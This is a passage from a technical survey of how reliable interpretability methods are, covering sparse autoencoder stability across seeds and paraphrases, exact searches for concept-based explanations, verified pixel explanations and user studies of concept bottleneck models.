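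along with 480 gradient computations. For 200 pairs, this comes to 19.2 million evaluations for each combination of data set, language model and SAE. If one graphics card could process 300 short texts per second (an assumed rate), the search would take about 18 hours. The untargeted version runs for only 10 iterations, so it takes a third as long.

Trying every token at every position would find the true worst case for one-token edits. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so this would take 4.1 million evaluations per pair, about 43 times as many as the search. All 200 pairs would take about a month at the assumed rate, or a day on 32 cards. The search tries at most 6,000 tokens at each position, or 2.3% of the vocabulary, so it could easily miss the best one. Testing every two-token replacement in a single text of 15 tokens would take about 700 years at the same rate.

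Li and colleagues say computing power limited their results. They ran everything on one A100 card with 80 GB of memory and expect more memory or more iterations to produce stronger attacks. The lowest overlap that a one-token edit can produce could therefore be lower than the 20–30% they found.

### Paraphrases and latents near the cut-off

A paraphrase may change most of a sentence's words but keep its meaning, so it tests an SAE without relying on edit distance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ latents with the highest scores for each input and set the rest to zero. In their main tests, on the small language model GPT-2, they grouped the latents by how often each was active.

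In the widest SAE, with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, common latents survived a paraphrase 95.6% of the time, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, survived only 58.5%. Some rare latents may represent a particular word or punctuation mark, and should switch off when a paraphrase removes it. But people train wide SAEs largely to find specific, rare concepts, so the low survival rate of rare latents matters.

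To find the cause, they varied the dictionary size and $k$ separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival rate of rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the dictionary size changed it by less than two percentage points. The larger $k$ also reduced reconstruction error, so a developer who chooses $k$ by that measure alone would tend to pick a less reliable SAE.

With a larger $k$, more latents score close to the cut-off between those the SAE keeps and those it drops. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. This may also explain why synonyms changed about 30% of the top latents in Li and colleagues' test but never switched off the strongest ones.

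Huang and colleagues then added a training term that keeps the latents that were active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. A tester can also use the distance to the cut-off as a quick warning, since measuring it takes only one pass over the text and no search.

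### Training the same dictionary twice

All these tests keep the SAE fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) examines how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed. It compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

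Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the rebuilt activations. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if both vectors match those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to 46 degrees). Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

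After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE, on average, had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly with each new seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unshared latents look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict when it was active with 86.5% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to represent short fragments inside longer words. Someone using only the second SAE might conclude that the language model had no concept of court citations.

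Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve), so different starting weights lead to different solutions. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the concepts a language model uses.

### Matching two dictionaries

The simplest way to match the latents of two dictionaries is to pair each latent in one with its nearest neighbour in the other, but this can use the same partner twice. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Both A1 and A2 would then be paired with B1. In a one-to-one matching, pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 1.00, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The second matching is better, although A1 doesn't get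 its nearest neighbour.

Finding the best one-to-one matching is called the assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ latents, so doubling the number of latents multiplies the time by eight. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

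In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training each SAE, with 73,728 latents on the smaller Gemma 2 model, took about 12 hours on an A100 card. At that rate, training nine SAEs takes 108 hours. Comparing all 36 pairs, at three hours per matching, takes another 108 hours on an ordinary processor. If the jobs ran one at a time, training 96 SAEs would take 48 days and matching all 4,560 pairs would take 570 days.

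Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs. To limit computation, they matched latents by nearest neighbour and compared only one SAE with the 95 others. The resulting set of matched latents had a 97.8% overlap with the set found by the Hungarian algorithm. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice of method made almost no difference to the proportion of latents counted as shared. Exact matching is therefore rarely worth the extra computation for a simple count of recurring latents.

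Reported consistency depends on the measure used. Song and colleagues report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs and argue that good consistency is achievable. Their figure is the average similarity of matched pairs, so it doesn't show what share of latents recur. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

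Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which any two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The conditions include near-perfect reconstruction and training data that cover a special set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ combinations, where $F$ is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, that number has more than 360 digits. They accept that nobody can verify this condition on real activations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that practical SAEs will agree.

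Disagreement between seeds also doesn't prove that either SAE is wrong. In one artificial data set with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. With more latents than features, several latents can represent the same feature well, and each run may learn a different set.

### Which latents recur

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table gives results for several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep most latents at zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the activations.

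| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs recur the most, but they leave 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. With 93 active latents, it explains as much variance as the best TopK SAE in the table and has about a third as many unstable latents. But stability shouldn't be the only criterion. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of SAE can detect only concepts with a certain geometry, so a very stable type may miss the same concepts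 every time.

Raising $k$ in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but increases the share of unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose found the same effect in Pythia. A larger $k$ also makes rare latents less likely to survive a paraphrase, so choosing $k$ for stability or robustness to paraphrase gives a smaller value than choosing it to minimise reconstruction error.

The unstable latents matter less to the language model than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents and measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations. Removing unstable latents had much less effect than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to represent surface features, such as capital letters or fragments of words.

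Although the unstable latents don't recur individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from one seed span roughly the same region of activation space as those from another. In the same way, two perpendicular axes of any orientation can describe positions on a flat map, so one run might learn north and east while another learns north-east and north-west. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This is reassuring about the SAE as a whole, but it doesn't help a user whose explanation names a single latent.

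### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its decoder vectors anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict them to weighted averages of real activations. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where $C$ contains the cluster centres, each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction with limited length. With centres at (2, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the decoder vector would be (1.5, 0.5) before the correction.

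The tests of the constrained SAE used vision models, not language models. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average similarity between matched decoder vectors across four runs was 0.93 for the constrained SAE, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE. Explained variance was nearly the same, at 89.3% for the constrained SAE and 89.5% for TopK.

The additional computation comes from the clustering and the larger number of weights. The clustering covers the whole data set, which for DINOv2 is over 250 million activation vectors. $W$ has 2,000 × 32,000 = 64 million entries, whereas an unconstrained dictionary of the same size has 1.5 million. A language-model SAE with 65,536 latents and the same 32,000 centres would require 2.1 billion entries.

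The way the dictionary is initialised may inflate the gain in stability. The published code starts $W$ as an identity matrix, so runs that use the same cluster centres also start from the same dictionary, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about an earlier study that found good matches between SAEs started from the same seed. Training a TopK SAE from the same cluster centres would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

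The constrained decoder vectors also resemble each other more than TopK's do. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for them, compared with 141.6 for TopK. If all the vectors have length one, about 17% of their total squared length lies along one shared direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Even unrelated vectors from two runs would then be somewhat similar. That similarity is too small to explain an average of 0.93, but it makes the comparison with TopK less fair.

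A separate test, in which repeatability alone would not raise accuracy, suggests that the constraint also improves the concepts. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own latent. With DINOv2, the constrained SAE averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for TopK.

For language models, Gerasimov and colleagues tried a different remedy. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. The drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

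### Comparison with random dictionaries

A dictionary could recur, or score well on other tests, without representing anything the language model uses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn very little. One version froze its decoder vectors at random values, and another froze its encoder the same way. A third let each decoder vector move at most 37 degrees from its random starting direction.

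The third version scored close to fully trained SAEs on the usual measures. When descriptions of the latents were used to predict when they are active, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts by changing latents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

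Calling this version "random" is an overstatement, because 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and the frozen decoder scored about 0.6 on fact editing. In one comparison, however, an SAE with a frozen random decoder matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. If two dictionaries consist of uniformly random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, practically no pair of latents across them will have a similarity above 0.7. An SAE can therefore score well on concept detection even if none of its latents recur between seeds.

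They also tested whether SAEs could recover 3,200 known features from artificial data. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The rare features that the SAEs missed are also the kind that paraphrases disturbed most in Huang and colleagues' tests.

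Checking whether latents recur across seeds can expose problems that the usual scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the latents could still get high scores, but few of the latents recurred, whereas a large share did in SAEs trained on the pretrained GPT-2. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that existing measures fail to separate trained from untrained SAEs in vision.

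The recurrence test also needs a random baseline, especially when compute is limited. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that an SAE trained with little compute can seem fully trained by its reconstruction error while its similarity to other seeds is within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. A tester who shortens training to run more seeds may therefore find instability that longer training would have reduced. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, training on ten times as many tokens only lowered the share of unstable latents from about 10% to about 8%, where it levelled off.

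## Exact search for the smallest set of concepts that fixes a prediction

The tests so far compute an explanation and then check how much it changes. Abductive and contrastive explanations include robustness in their definitions. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that fixes the predicted label whatever happens to the other concepts, and a contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Neither set would keep its property if any concept were removed from it.

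### Four concepts, sixteen combinations

Suppose a network gives the concept "striped" a weight of 3, "four-legged" 2, "mane" 2 and "grass" 1, and labels a picture "zebra" if the concepts left in it have a total weight of at least 5. A picture with all four concepts has a total weight of 8. Keeping or erasing each concept gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and seven of them still produce "zebra".

Three of those seven are abductive explanations: striped and four-legged; striped and mane; and four-legged, mane and grass. Each has a total weight of exactly 5, so removing any concept changes the label. The other four combinations contain one of these sets plus at least one unnecessary concept. A contrastive explanation has to remove a total weight of at least 4, and there are four of them: striped with any one of the other three concepts, and four-legged with mane.

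Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. If an abductive and a contrastive explanation had no concept in common, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. Search algorithms use this overlap to propose new candidates from the explanations they have already found.

Each extra concept doubles the number of combinations. With $K$ concepts there are $2^K$, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 concepts.

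Deleting concepts one at a time takes only $K$ checks, but it may not find the smallest set. If "striped" is erased first from the full set of four, the remaining total is 5, so the deletion is allowed, but none of the other three concepts can then be erased. Erasing "grass" and then "mane" instead leaves "striped" and "four-legged", which also can't be reduced further and is the smallest possible size.

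This shortcut works here because restoring a concept never lowers the zebra score, but in a real network it might. If restoring "saddle" changed the label to "horse", a set could pass the check with all other concepts erased and still fail to guarantee "zebra".

### Erasing concepts from activations

Canizales and colleagues apply these definitions to image classifiers, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 common words. They take each concept's direction from CLIP's text encoder, so they need no labelled images. They use a fitted linear map to convert the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, erase concepts there, and use a second map to convert the result back. The last part of the classifier then produces a label.

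Erasing one concept can weaken another. Suppose an activation vector is (2, 1), "wheel" is the direction (1, 0) and "road" is (0.6, 0.8). Each concept's strength is the dot product of its direction with the activation, which is 2 for both. Removing the part of the activation along "wheel" leaves (0, 1), which also reduces the strength of "road" to 0.8. Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho, which looks for the smallest change to the activation that sets the erased strengths to zero and preserves all the others. Here it gives (0, 2.5), which keeps the strength of "road" at 2.

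The paper compares Ortho with two earlier methods. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a short weighted list of concepts and sets some of the weights to zero. LEACE computes a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept in the training data. LEACE is slow because it needs a new transformation for every combination of erased concepts.

There are also three search algorithms. The simplest tries every set of one or two concepts, which comes to 45,150 sets for a vocabulary of 300. The second, XpEnum, runs for up to 250 rounds. It proposes candidate sets that share a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far, then shrinks these candidates by deleting concepts. The third takes the explanations found for individual images and tries each one on all the other images in the group.

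With Ortho or SpLiCE, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, or less than a second per image. Trying all the small sets took one and a half to two hours. The third algorithm averaged five hours with Ortho and two with SpLiCE. With LEACE, XpEnum often hit the ten-hour limit before finding any abductive explanation.

A few short explanations usually covered a whole group of images. Among pictures that a ResNet18 correctly labelled "car", keeping the concept "taxi" and erasing all other concepts preserved the label in 86% of cases, and keeping only "flight" preserved it in 88%. "Flight" had a negative strength in those pictures, meaning they resembled it less than the average picture does.

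However, the explanations depended heavily on the erasure method. For the same car images and network, the most common contrastive explanation under Ortho had six concepts and applied to 19% of the images. Under SpLiCE it was "civic" alone and applied to 47%, and under LEACE it was "wheel" together with a negative "barrier" and applied to 89%. A logically exact definition therefore doesn't make the explanation robust to the choice of erasure method, which most users would never notice.

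### How often the shortcut fails

All three algorithms assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original label into a different one. Canizales and colleagues tested this with Ortho by taking common abductive explanations and restoring up to ten other concepts, one by one. In the eight groups of images with enough data, the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the group. They describe this as a probabilistic version of the guarantee, but a single failure disproves the claim that a set is sufficient regardless of which other concepts are present.

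Contrastive explanations are safer, because anyone can erase the set and see whether the label changes. Canizales and colleagues prove that the one-pass check gives the right definition here even without the assumption. They conclude that violations don't affect the algorithms' correctness, which is slightly too strong for the algorithms that shrink sets by deletion. Suppose erasing A, B and C together changes the label, erasing any two doesn't, and erasing A alone does. Deletion tests the three pairs and stops, so it returns all three concepts even though A would have been enough.

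### An exact check for a linear layer

In some networks the worst case needs no such assumption. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, treat each neuron in the layer before the output as a concept. They require that the output layer is linear and that every neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1. For a set $S$ of neurons held at their actual values, the smallest possible lead over a rival class $k$ is

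$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta_k + \sum_{q \in S} x_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q)$$

Here $x_q$ is the activation of neuron $q$, $\Delta_q$ is the predicted class's weight on that neuron minus the rival's, and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the two classes' constant terms. Each free neuron takes the value that most reduces the lead, which is 0 if $\Delta_q$ is positive and 1 if it is negative. The set guarantees the label if the lead is positive for every rival.

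In a made-up example with one rival class, the activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weight differences are 3, 2 and −1, and the constant is −0.8. With all three neurons fixed, the lead is 3.0. Freeing the first neuron can reduce the lead by up to 2.7, the second by 1.6 and the third by 0.5. If we try to free them in that order, we can free only the first, so the explanation consists of the second and third neurons. If we start with the neuron that reduces the lead least, we can free the third and the second, so the explanation is the first neuron alone.

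With several rival classes, no single order is best, because a neuron may matter against one class and not another. Hoarau and colleagues therefore compare three rules. Unordered frees neurons in numerical order. LowGain starts with the neurons that reduce the lead least in total across all rivals. MaxMin recalculates at every step and frees the neuron that leaves the largest worst-case lead. The table gives averages for a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds.

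| Rule | Neurons kept, out of 512 | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered | 434 | 5.0 ms |
| LowGain | 372 | 6.2 ms |
| MaxMin | 354 | 331 ms |

LowGain is the sensible choice, since MaxMin takes 53 times as long to find an explanation that is 5% shorter. Integer programming could find the shortest possible explanation, but Hoarau and colleagues consider it impractical for large numbers of neurons.

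Even the shortest of these explanations is far too long to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested a limit of 32 concepts, and these neurons don't have names. Hoarau and colleagues show the neurons as a heat map instead, but the guarantee covers only the neurons. The explanations are long partly because the free neurons may take any combination of values between 0 and 1, including combinations that no image produces. The method also requires bounds on the neurons' values, but the common ReLU activation has no upper limit, so a user would have to estimate one from data and accept a weaker, statistical guarantee.

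The same formula could repair part of the concept method. Ortho subtracts a fixed vector for each erased concept, regardless of which others are erased. If the remaining steps are also linear, as they are when only the output layer is left and nothing rescales the vector, each concept changes the predicted class's lead over a rival class by a fixed amount. The worst case then erases every free concept that increases the lead and restores every one that reduces it. Finding it for 300 concepts and ten classes takes a few thousand additions, and the result is exact without the assumption that failed in up to half the checks.

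### The best formula for a neuron

Exact search can also describe what a single neuron responds to. A compositional explanation is a logical formula such as "(cat OR car) AND white". Its score is the number of pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds, so a perfect match scores 1.

With 1,198 concepts and three ways to connect them, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Researchers normally use beam search, which keeps only the best few formulas at each length and extends those. It can miss the best formula if that formula's first two concepts score poorly on their own.

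In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) find the logical formula of concepts that best matches a neuron's activations by ruling out most other formulas without scoring them. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels. "White" covers 30 of these and 40 others, while "table" covers 20 of these and 10 others. "White OR table" must then cover between 30 and 50 of the active pixels and between 40 and 50 of the rest. Its score, the intersection over union, is therefore between 30/150 = 0.20 and 50/140 = 0.36. If another formula is certain to score at least 0.40, the algorithm can drop this one without looking at the images. A similar upper bound applies to every formula that extends a partial one, so one comparison can eliminate a whole branch of the search. When two concepts never overlap, the counts are exact and the bounds are tighter.

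The running time depends mostly on how much the concepts overlap. The exact search took 0.08 seconds per neuron with 25 concepts that never overlap, 91 seconds with 847 such concepts, and 5,768 seconds (96 minutes) with 1,198 concepts that often overlap. In the last case, plain beam search took about as long, but a beam search guided by some of the same bounds took 123 seconds. At those rates, the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 would take 34 days with the exact search and 18 hours with the guided beam search.

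La Rosa and Gilpin assume that each formula takes 0.005 seconds to try. At that rate, trying all 15 billion formulas would take about 21,000 hours per neuron. They estimate 400 million hours, apparently because they count every elementary operation as a separate formula. Even by the lower estimate, the exact search is thousands of times faster than brute force.

Beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161, but the loss in score was small. Where the two searches disagreed, exact search raised the average score from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons scoring below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so many of the corrected explanations describe neurons that no formula fits well.

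Two explanations with the same score can make different claims. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", but no picture in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room, so that part of the claim was untested. The exact search found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score and doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms. Even an exact search, however, finds the optimal explanation only for one collection of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that about half of the neurons they compared got very different labels from two collections.

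### Proving an explanation over pixels

Methods that work directly on pixels illustrate how much computation a full proof can take. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) define an explanation as a set of pixels such that changing all the others, each by up to a fixed amount, can never alter the label. A program called a verifier must prove this for every brightness in the range. It calculates bounds on the network's output and, if they are too loose, splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off. The number of cases can double with every split, so the verifier has a time limit, after which it stops without an answer.

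In practice, this leaves many pixels undecided. The standard procedure puts such a pixel in the explanation and holds it fixed in later checks, while the relaxed definition puts it in a separate "unknown" group and lets it keep varying. The table compares the two on a network with about 25,000 ReLUs, averaged over only ten images, and one with about 230,000, averaged over only three.

| Network and data | Time, standard | Time, relaxed | Inputs kept, standard | Inputs kept, relaxed | Of these, unknown |
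|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | 45 min | 10 min | 248 | 255 | 94 |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 h | 19 min | 461 | 462 | 252 |
| Larger, MNIST | 4.0 h | 74 min | 452 | 457 | 249 |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 7.1 h | 1.8 h | 731 | 733 | 266 |

The relaxed explanations are less than 3% larger, and the verifier produces them three to eight times faster. It is faster because letting more pixels vary makes it easier to find an altered image with a different label, which ends the check early.

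Both versions keep the main guarantee that changing pixels outside the explanation, within the allowed range, cannot change the label. The relaxed definition no longer guarantees that every pixel inside the explanation is necessary. An unknown pixel may be unnecessary, and some of the others may be too, because the altered image that seems to show their importance may also change unknown pixels, which the explanation holds fixed.

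The standard procedure is meant to guarantee more than the relaxed version, but on these networks it found no altered image that changed the prediction for any of the pixels it kept, so it didn't prove that any of them was necessary. Provably minimal explanations have so far been feasible only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. In the relaxed version, the pixels with a known altered image give a person a smaller group to look at first. On one MNIST digit, these pixels outlined how to turn it into a different digit.

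### What complexity theory adds

Better engineering may not make these searches fast. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys what is known about the hardest cases. For a ReLU network, deciding whether some change below a given size flips the label is NP-complete. A proposed change is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly.

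Deciding whether a sufficient set below a given size exists is probably harder still. The problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and even checking a proposed set can take very long, because the check has to confirm that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the prediction. This is why Canizales and colleagues need an extra assumption for abductive explanations but not for the basic check of a contrastive one.

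Both questions can be answered in polynomial time for a perceptron, a single linear classifier with two classes, by sorting the features by their contribution. Artelt and colleagues list the same result for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature never lowers the output. For sufficient sets, this can only refer to sets that cannot be shrunk, because finding the smallest one can still be NP-hard. For example, if a model predicts "zebra" whenever at least one concept remains from each group on a list, finding its smallest sufficient set means finding the fewest concepts that include at least one from every group, which is an NP-hard problem. Deleting concepts one at a time is therefore efficient for monotonic classifiers only because the set it finds need not be the smallest.

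Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the search easier either. Artelt and colleagues study counterfactuals scored by the error in the output plus the size of the change. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, such as concepts that are either kept or erased, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless P = NP. But these results describe how the work grows in the worst case. They don't rule out fast searches on typical networks, and with 20 concepts one can try every combination.

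### Searching for broken rules

A tester can write down a rule and look for an image that breaks it, instead of looking for the concepts behind one prediction. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) give the example "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They propose attaching a linear detector for each concept to a layer of the trained network, then using gradient search to find a small change to the image that makes the detectors and the label contradict the rule.

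Gradient search needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so it uses degrees of truth instead of true and false. One option is to multiply these degrees. Take the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. If the network gives "red" 0.9, "octagonal" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.3, the rule is broken to the degree 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504, and the search tries to raise this number.

An ordinary attack succeeds as soon as the stop sign loses its label, even if the network no longer detects red. An attack on the rule must also keep both concepts detected. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that its successful outputs are therefore a subset of the ordinary attack's, and they hypothesise that this will make the search more efficient. It seems at least as likely to make the search less efficient, since a smaller set of outputs is harder to reach and the smallest successful change can't be smaller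 than the ordinary attack's. Their short position paper has no experiments, so the question is open.

The approach can find errors that an attack on the label would miss. For the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign", a successful attack may leave the label unchanged and only make the octagon detector fail. It is unclear whether that reveals a fault in the network or only in the added detector.

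### Whether fewer features save work

XpEnum takes less than a second per image, compared with 45 minutes or more for standard verified explanations on pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and the concept vocabularies have 150 to 300 words, so deleting one feature at a time takes only three to five times fewer checks. Most of the speedup comes from making each check easier. The verifier covers a continuous range of images, whereas the concept method runs the last part of the network once on a single altered vector.

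A vocabulary of tens of concepts would allow a complete search, but it may leave many predictions unexplained. Canizales and colleagues erased whole vocabularies from the activations of a CLIP classifier. Erasing 50 concepts changed the label for fewer than half the images under Ortho and SpLiCE, two of the three erasure methods. Changing the label for 75% of images under all three methods took 150 concepts. An image that keeps its label after losing every concept has no contrastive explanation in that vocabulary, and its abductive explanation is the empty set.

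The guarantee also depends on whether erasing "wheels" removes the information about wheels. Canizales and colleagues checked this with separately trained concept detectors. On pictures with wheels, the wheel detector's average reading fell from 0.92 to 0.79 after they erased "wheels", and to 0.84 after they erased the unrelated concept "ears" instead. For VGG19, moving the activations to CLIP's space and back with nothing erased cut the reading for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. The detectors may be inaccurate on activations that no real image would produce, so these figures don't prove that the erasure failed. But given these figures, "taxi suffices for car" is a statement about the vector called "taxi", two fitted maps and an erasure formula, none of which anyone has verified.

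The definition also does not cover small changes to the image, which can alter the concept strengths before the search begins. Ruling out this effect would require a pixel verifier or randomized smoothing in addition to the concept search, which would bring back much of the computation saved by using concepts.

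## What concept-based explanations offer and what they give up

Researchers adopted concepts mainly because people can read them, though exact search also runs faster on concepts than on pixels. A heat map of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 weights, whereas a list of concepts can be kept to 32 or fewer, which most people prefer. People can also use concepts to learn things that a heat map can't show, such as what the model would predict if a bird's throat were black. Poeta and colleagues add that some gradient-based maps may not change even when random weights replace the network's own.

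Their survey also describes concept-based explanations as more stable than pixel-based ones, but this is doubtful as a general rule. The 2018 comparison on handwritten digits used different units for the two kinds of explanation, and later attacks changed the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicted without changing its predicted label.

The other benefits depend on each concept meaning what its name says. If the unit called "white throat" responds to something else, the list of concepts is still easy to read but wrong. Besides any accuracy lost to stability training, avoiding this takes work, because someone has to define the concepts, label examples of them and check the result.

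### Letting people correct the concepts

Koh and colleagues found that replacing a bottleneck model's wrong concept values with the true ones made its labels more accurate, but a program made those corrections. People making them by hand may overlook errors or change correct values.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people. Each person classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of two sparrow species. The models used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and classified eight of the ten items correctly. The table gives people's accuracy with four levels of help.

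| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the label made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either task. But on the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

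About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the label only (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues doubt that the increase is simply due to the remaining people being more motivated, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. The evidence is still weak, since removing the least active people from only one group undoes the random assignment.

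People changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones. If a model got 95 of 100 concepts right, people editing at these rates would fix fewer than two errors and introduce nearly five. They would fix more errors than they introduced only if the model got fewer than about 87 right. The real damage may be smaller, because some edits were probably experiments that people later reversed.

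More accurate concept values also don't guarantee more accurate labels. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a bottleneck model. Their edits mostly improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the model's labels, which suggests the model weighs concepts differently from doctors. Doctors who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

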